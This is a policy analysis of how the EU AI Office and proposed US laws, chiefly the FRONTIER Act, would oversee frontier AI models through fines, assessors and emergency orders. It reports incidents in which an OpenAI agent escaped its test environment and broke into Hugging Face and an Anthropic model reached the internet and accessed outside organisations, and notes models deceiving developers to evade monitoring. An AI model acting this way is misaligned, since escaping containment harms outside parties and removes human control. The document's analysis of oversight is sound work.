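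A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms in its preamble that following the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission can adjust thresholds and publish guidelines, but it has no general power to write new duties for developers. Its rule-making power is therefore weaker than that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

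### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission will usually begin with Article 91, which lets it request the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

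Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access through the interface that ordinary developers use, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. The quoted wording looks broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, which the British institute can get only if the company that made the model agrees.

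Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this makes the strongest measures easier to justify than a milder one. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

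Many cases may end before that point. A developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter under *Article 93, EU AI Act*. EU competition cases often end this way. This avoids years of litigation but leaves the meaning of the law unclear for other companies.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

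The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because a company that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains. In symbols, for a turnover of *T*:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger company. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company only for a deliberate or negligent breach, and when setting the fine it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

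Even a fine of €1.5 billion might cost a large developer less than losing access to the European market. Neither threat helps the AI Office much once a developer has published a model's weights.

### The scientific panel

The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use any of its powers, but is not obliged to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf.

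According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interest. No more than three may come from any one country. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

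The panel started late. Developers of general-purpose models had to obey the Act from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission didn't announce the panel's members until June 2026, when the year was almost over (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026).

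### A general-purpose model inside a medical device

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them. Suppose a Dutch company uses an American developer's model in software that detects tumours on scans. The AI Office supervises the model. An independent assessor, known as a notified body, normally checks the software before the company can sell it, and national authorities supervise it afterwards.

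If the software started missing tumours after the developer updated the model, the Dutch authority might need information that only the developer had. It could ask the AI Office for help, and the Office would have 30 days to pass on whatever it considered relevant. The Dutch company could also complain directly to the Office. *Article 89, EU AI Act* requires the complaint to state the facts and explain which rule the developer broke. No US agency has comparable authority over the model.

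The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems (the products that contain models) when the same corporate group built both the system and the model. The Office also has authority over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain in charge of medical devices and other products with their own safety laws, even when one group built both the product and its model. Other exceptions cover critical infrastructure, courts, and some systems that banks and police forces provide.

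The AI Office is responsible for ChatGPT on both grounds, because OpenAI built the model and the product, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. That designation also brings it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which a different Commission team enforces. The researcher Lena-Maria Böswald has proposed that the two teams connect their risk assessments (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

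For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €6.8 million a day for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. These powers cover systems rather than the models themselves, but the amendments let the Office use what it finds for any purpose under the Act, so an inspection about ChatGPT could apparently produce evidence about the model behind it. The larger obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, where EU inspectors cannot compel entry.

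The amendments also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards were late, and many national authorities were not ready. In the tumour example, the Commission can already enforce the rules on the model, but the Act's main requirements for the software itself do not yet apply.

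### The first inquiries

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

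By then two developers had disclosed serious incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

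Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Before fining either company, it would have to send that company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

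### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. Virkkunen disagrees, and The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported her assurance that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents.

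The OpenAI case is particularly awkward for the Commission because OpenAI itself found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026) cites this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the Act can still apply to a model that a company never releases. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helped to build the next version of ChatGPT might not qualify for that exclusion. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", and a test in California does not clearly fit that definition.

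The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about how it performs. The Commission could also argue that this exclusion applies because the agents reached the real world, but that argument looks weak because the companies had intended to keep them inside a simulation.

The Commission would do better to focus on the models that the two companies already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires the companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that a company's methods for containing and assessing its models were poor, without claiming that the test itself broke the law. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could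 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if an agent ran on a model already on sale, or on an early version of one.

The exemption makes sense for most research, since a university should not need a compliance department to train an experimental model. It works badly for agents, because an agent can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it. If the courts side with the companies, the EU would have to change the Act, which need not take many years. The Commission announced the recent amendments in November 2025, and the AI Office's new powers applied less than nine months later, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

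### Burden, staff and independence

Companies complain that the Act is expensive to follow and puts Europe at a disadvantage. The EU partly accepted this in the July amendments, where it acknowledged that late standards had made the burden heavier than expected and extended several concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. The complaint is much less convincing for frontier models. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations usually costs millions of euros, and companies that can afford that can also afford to test the result. Many of them had published safety frameworks before the Act required any. The maximum fine is harder on a small developer, because €15 million can be a far larger share of its income than the 3% limit for a large company.

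Other critics think the AI Office enforces too little. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political group as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted. The Office had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 but no legal powers.

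The Commission can reply that most of the safety unit has a technical background, that the EU's cybersecurity agency helps, and that it can hire outside experts for evaluations. That should be enough to study a few models closely, but probably not to follow every major release from a dozen developers while also fighting two of them in court. The amendments call for adequate resources and more permanent experts, but only in the preamble, which does not oblige anyone to provide the money.

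The objection about independence is more serious, because the officials who investigate an American developer work for the same Commission that negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European industry. According to Uuk's summary of a *New York Times* report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, and feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow. A separate agency would be more distant from these pressures.

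The Commission has nonetheless enforced competition law against the largest American technology companies for decades, helped by its political weight. EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines, which protects developers from an unfair decision. The public has less protection when the Commission quietly drops a case, because outsiders can rarely persuade a court to make it open one.

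## The FRONTIER Act: a rule-making office, licensed assessors and emergency orders

No American office has powers like the AI Office's. The main bill that would create such powers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It would set up an office in the Commerce Department to write binding rules for frontier developers. The largest developers would have to open their records to private assessors, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model in an emergency. Developers would not need government approval before releasing a model.

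Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed the bill over seven weeks from part of their June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The House referred it to two committees on the day they introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, had hoped that a committee would amend and vote on it that month. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add requirements on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

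### Three tiers of developer

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on how much the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months, and each adds duties to those of the tier below.

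| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register |
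| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The thresholds cover three years, so average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year is enough for the top tier. Revenue from any business counts, so Google would qualify on its advertising revenue alone.

But a company leaves the bottom tier only if it meets both the spending test and the revenue test. A research company could spend $20 billion of its investors' money on frontier models, sell almost nothing, and stay in the bottom tier. It would need no safety framework, auditor or assessor, and would not have to publish anything until it released a model. That is a strange result in a bill that otherwise deals closely with models used only inside a company. Dropping the revenue test would fix this and hardly affect small firms, since few of them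 spend $1 billion on AI.

Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Hugging Face break-in would presumably have counted as a loss of control, however small the damage, if the model was above the compute threshold.

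### What the 10^26 threshold misses

That proviso matters a great deal. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of them had advanced the frontier.

Assuming that Kaplan counted the same training as the bill would, those models are not frontier models under the bill. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. It could release a model below the threshold without publishing a report on it, and would not have to tell the government if someone stole the weights. An assessor would have no duty to examine the model, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it unless it derived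 from a model already subject to such an order.

The mismatch will probably get worse. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, abilities that took 10^26 operations when the bill became law would take 2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after that. The office that administers the law could raise the threshold but never lower it.

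This limit conflicts with the bill's requirement that the office set the threshold at the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk and take algorithmic efficiency into account. Gains in efficiency are nearly always a reason to lower the threshold. Yet a review, due at least every two years, could only raise it or leave it unchanged. The European Commission, by contrast, can lower its threshold of 10^25 and can designate individual models below it.

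One reason to limit the office in this way is that companies do not want an agency that can extend its own reach. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, emphasises that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. Another reason is that cheaper hardware will push some unremarkable models past any fixed threshold. However, the money tests already exempt small companies from the expensive duties, so a lower compute threshold would only require them to publish reports on their models and to report incidents.

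Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outside experts cannot tell whether a model exceeds the compute threshold, the government would largely have to rely on what the developer reports, because the bill gives the new office no general power to demand training records or enter premises. Defining frontier models partly by test results, as the June executive order does for cyber abilities, would be harder to administer but would at least target the right models.

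### An office with 180 days to write its rules

The head of the new office would be the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations through the usual notice-and-comment procedure:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary must then review at least once a year
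- rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a developer has changed a model enough to need a new public report, or changed its framework enough to need a published justification

The last of these is the kind of express delegation that courts still respect after *Loper Bright*. If a developer argued that adding a feature to its model was not a "substantial modification", it would be challenging an office that Congress had told to decide what counts as one.

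The Under Secretary's power to make rules about safety frameworks is less certain. A framework must explain how the developer sets its own risk thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release or use a model, and protects the weights. The bill does not set any thresholds, and a developer could dispute the Under Secretary's power to do so. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), calls the rule-making authority "narrow" and says frameworks must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that requires developers to have a framework, and sets the penalty for breaching that duty, does not mention those regulations. A court would probably read the two sections together, though adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

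The deadline is tight because the fixed waiting periods for an American regulation take about two months, which leaves four for finding an Under Secretary, hiring staff, drafting, White House review and answering comments. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office's only basis in the bill is one line in the definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. The June draft would have given CAISI both, but the July bill doesn't mention CAISI. The new office could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

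Congress could fix this defect in an ordinary spending bill. It would be serious if left alone, because so much of the bill depends on the office. For instance, the duty to hire an IVO does not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. An office with no staff could therefore delay the assessments indefinitely without anyone breaking the law.

The office would also have little independence. The President nominates the department's other Under Secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the Secretary alone would choose the office's Under Secretary and could presumably dismiss that person too.

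### How much risk would be acceptable

The bill keeps the June draft's thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded human control. A thousand small thefts would not count unless they formed one incident. A fall in share prices would not count either.

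The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic defended Fable in June by arguing that other models could reproduce the same exploit, but that argument would not fit this exclusion. Anthropic might still claim that help from any widely available model is "publicly available" under the weapons clause, and a court would have to decide.

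An IVO judges whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In symbols, if the expected benefits are *B* and a disaster costing *C* has probability *p*, the model passes when

*B* > *p* × *C*

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass the bill's test, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the danger. Under this test, the more useful a model is, the more danger it may pose to people who never use it. Nuclear law, by contrast, requires a plant to provide adequate protection however useful its electricity is. Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster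 well, so a developer with an optimistic forecast of benefits could justify almost any model. The Under Secretary could and should reduce this problem by setting strict minimum requirements for assessments.

### One assessment, from licence to publication

A testing firm that wants to become an IVO sends the Under Secretary a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will check that developers correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors' staff. The Under Secretary may license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

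A very large developer then hires the firm and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the developer uses only internally. The developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, but the firm must disclose in its report any material limit on what it could examine.

The firm has to report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which prevents the developer from softening the findings first. If the report arrives on March 1, the rest of the schedule is:

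- By March 15, the developer describes in writing what it has done or intends to do about the firm's recommendations.
- Within seven days of receiving that reply, so by March 22 at the latest, the firm gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the firm's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

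The developer does not have to publish its reply or the assessor's later opinion, so the public could learn that the assessor had recommended better protection against theft without ever finding out whether the developer agreed to provide it.

If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the firm must report again within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. A firm that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

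A developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misrepresents its response faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports.

But the bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out the firm's recommendations. Suppose the firm finds that a model's safeguards against helping with bioweapons are too weak, the developer replies that it will improve them next year, and the firm considers that too late. The developer has met every deadline and told the truth. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the phrase could refer to corrective action by the firm rather than the developer. As the text stands, bad publicity is the main pressure on the developer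 until the danger becomes imminent enough for an emergency order.

### What happens to an assessor that gets it wrong

An assessor that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe that the model later helped to cause, but the model's developer would not. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the representatives of people who died, could sue the assessor. They would have to prove wilful misconduct, as defined in the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines, by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that had followed its obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion of equipment in a cyberattack would have no claim against even a dishonest assessor.

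Without some immunity there might be no assessors, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any testing firm. The case for shielding a dishonest firm from liability for property damage seems weaker.

A careless assessor mainly risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the assessor's plan was materially misleading, if its methods became obsolete, or if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or broke its duties under the law. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model that the assessor verified fails to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

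This last ground gives assessors a strong reason to report concerns, and perhaps to list every one they can think of to protect themselves. The Under Secretary might also be reluctant to use it if only two or three firms held licences, because revoking one could leave a large developer with no assessor.

IVO staff would at least work for a separate company, unlike the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. But the developer would still choose the firm and presumably pay it. The bill bans paying a large developer's annual auditor according to the result, and bans either company from having a financial interest in the other. It leaves most of the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. GAO would report to Congress every year on whether the assessors were really independent and whether there were enough of them.

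### An emergency order, day by day

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too immediate for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The table shows how an order would proceed if the developer waited until the last day to ask for a hearing.

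| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 132 | A final order issued on day 42 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

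A developer has good reason to apply sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. If the developer applied on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. Otherwise no assessment is required, which gives the department a perverse incentive not to publish any methods.

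Each order must state the conditions that would end it and describe a fix if one exists. The developer can ask the Secretary to rescind the order and must get an answer within 14 days.

The Secretary could tailor such an order to the specific danger, for example by banning access for unverified users or whenever a particular filter was switched off. By contrast, the Commerce Department had to frame its June action against Fable and Mythos as a ban on foreigners because it was using export law. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so it could do little about weights that unrelated people had already downloaded.

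Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For one violation lasting 90 days the maximum is

90 × $10 million = $900 million

Two separate violations over the same period would double the penalty. The richest developers could pay that, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, and executives would probably take the threat of prison more seriously.

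### When a court could step in

The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is much better than what Anthropic got in June, but the person who issued the order still decides whether it was justified.

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception does not seem to cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a company for its political views.

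If the Secretary rescinded a provisional order or let it lapse, there would be no final order and so, apparently, no court review. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, and under the bill the government could have imposed a suspension of that length without defending it before a judge. The Secretary could not just repeat the order, since a second provisional order against the same conduct requires materially different facts. Even so, a wrongful 45-day suspension could deprive a developer of a large part of a model's useful life. Judges are badly placed to assess a secret cyber threat within hours, but a brief court review in the second week would not slow the response to a real emergency.

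After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge reviews whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence, without deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous. Judges can ordinarily suspend a government order temporarily if the challenger will probably win, but here the same test applies to a suspension, so the judge would apparently have to find the order unlawful first. Either side can appeal within 30 days. A developer cannot ignore the order and then challenge its validity when the government sues for penalties.

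### The only federal route

Alongside the emergency power, the Act would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other law to limit a frontier model if a substantial part of the reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an action would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause would force the government to follow a published procedure instead of improvising as it did with export controls in June.

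The clause might not have prevented the June action, though, because it applies only when the government acts on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could avoid the procedure by describing the danger as espionage, or as the gradual copying of American technology by foreign companies. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos, it cited "diversion risks", which might fall outside the clause. A court could question the official reason, but it would need evidence of evasion, which governments rarely put in writing.

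The clause also protects only frontier models, so it depends on the 10^26 compute threshold. If a capable model used less compute than that, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, but could still try export controls. The bill would then give the developer no right to a hearing and set no date for the restriction to expire. Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold, has more reason than most companies to want a better definition of a frontier model.

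### What states could no longer do

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was the most contentious part of the June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

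The July bill addresses much of that complaint. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws, regulate how companies and individuals use AI, and set conditions for AI that state governments buy. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law. But the new preemption has no end date, whereas the June version would have ended after three years.

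The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would leave existing state laws unaffected. It could also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which supports the broader reading.

On that reading, states would have to stop enforcing those laws before the federal replacements existed. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and assessments could take much longer to begin. If the licensing rules took the full six months and the first IVO got its licence three months later, developers would not have to hire an IVO until 21 months after the bill became law, and the first report might come six months after that. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, wants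 Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal rules are ready. Such a provision would be easy to draft and would add little burden for developers, since they already comply with the state laws.

The clause could also stop states from requiring incident reports about smaller models that no federal rule covers. On incident reporting, it applies to "an AI model" of any size, while the federal duty to report covers only models above 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of this year's Claude models fall below that threshold. States could argue that they can still require disclosure and audits for smaller models, because on those subjects the clause refers to "catastrophic risks," which the bill defines as risks from frontier models.

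### Who supports it and who doubts it

Most of the published praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection by Trahan's office, so it is a friendly sample. But several contributors had disliked the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted that it still had flaws.

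Supporters like the FRONTIER Act for different reasons. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours light regulation, likes that it covers only a handful of companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, values the view it would give of whole companies, including their internal use of AI, and thinks outside assessors would be better than another improvised response from the White House. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing assessors can keep up with the technology but fixed rules cannot. He describes the assessors as accountable for real-world outcomes, though that accountability comes through their licences and hardly at all through legal liability.

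Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" in an analysis that Trahan's office circulated. Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the analysis, wants binding rules for evaluating and managing risks both before and after a company releases a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would still decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but it would have to write down how it makes that decision and follow that procedure.

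People who want a stronger regulator will object on this point. Roll Call reported in June that a safety group thought the discussion draft did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill is tougher because it requires faster incident reports and adds an emergency power, but it still gives the government no power to act on a bad assessment short of an emergency. Though enthusiastic, Bullock expected even this version to be "a pretty heavy lift" to pass.

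## Other proposals in Congress: a board, a department or a judge

The FRONTIER Act would put a new Commerce Department office in charge of frontier models. Four other proposals would rely on the Energy Department, a board of officials and experts, or a federal judge. Congress had not enacted any of them by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Power to set binding standards | Testing |
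|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Energy Department | No, but it must recommend a permanent system to Congress | Compulsory before release, with no fixed length |
| Warner, July 2026 | A board inside NIST, with the National Security Agency (NSA) as tester | No | NSA gets access 21 days before release |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim, September 2026 | A board in the Commerce Department | Yes | Access 45 days before release |
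| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Commerce Department, which must ask a court to block a model | No | Periodic checks by a private evaluator |

### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would require the Energy Secretary to set up a testing programme within 90 days and every developer of an advanced AI system to take part. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department is better suited to this work than its name suggests, because its laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and have experience keeping secrets.

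The Secretary could demand a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how the developer built it. CAISI can only ask for them. Developers would have to cooperate once they took steps towards a training run, long before they had a product to sell. The department's testers would have to try jailbreaks at least as good as those they expected in the real world, then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found.

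The bill makes testing compulsory but does not require pre-market approval. It bans a developer from releasing a system if the developer has not taken part in the programme or has withheld information, but a bad report would have no automatic consequences. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release a model that had helped the testers to design a nerve agent.

In practice the difference might be smaller. The bill does not define what counts as taking part in the tests or limit how long they may last, so the department could argue that a developer has not taken part until the tests are over. A Secretary who disliked the early results could keep testing, which would give them an informal veto with no criteria and no appeal. A fixed time limit would prevent this.

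The ban also covers only access outside the developer's custody. A company could keep using an untested model internally, although the Secretary could still demand information about it. The ban would not have prevented the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, because the agent escaped from a test before any release.

The bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for violations and no maximum. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could impose at most $1 million a day for one ordinary violation. A high minimum is hard on small developers, since a start-up that mishandled a request for documents would face the same minimum as Google.

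The programme is meant mainly to inform later legislation and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing, a new agency or monitoring of computing hardware. The Secretary would also have to prepare options, including "potential nationalization", for use if artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed likely to arise.

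Testing models before legislating is a reasonable way to avoid bad rules. But a recommendation would take about a year, and Congress would then have to pass another law. Until it did, the government could learn that a model was dangerous and have no new power to act on it.

### Warner's board inside NIST

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed dividing the work differently in July 2026. Under his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a board at NIST would identify dangerous abilities in AI models. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would test the models. The Attorney General would enforce the law.

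The Commerce and Treasury Secretaries and the heads of NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would each choose at least one member of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Every member would need a security clearance and have to disclose relevant financial ties.

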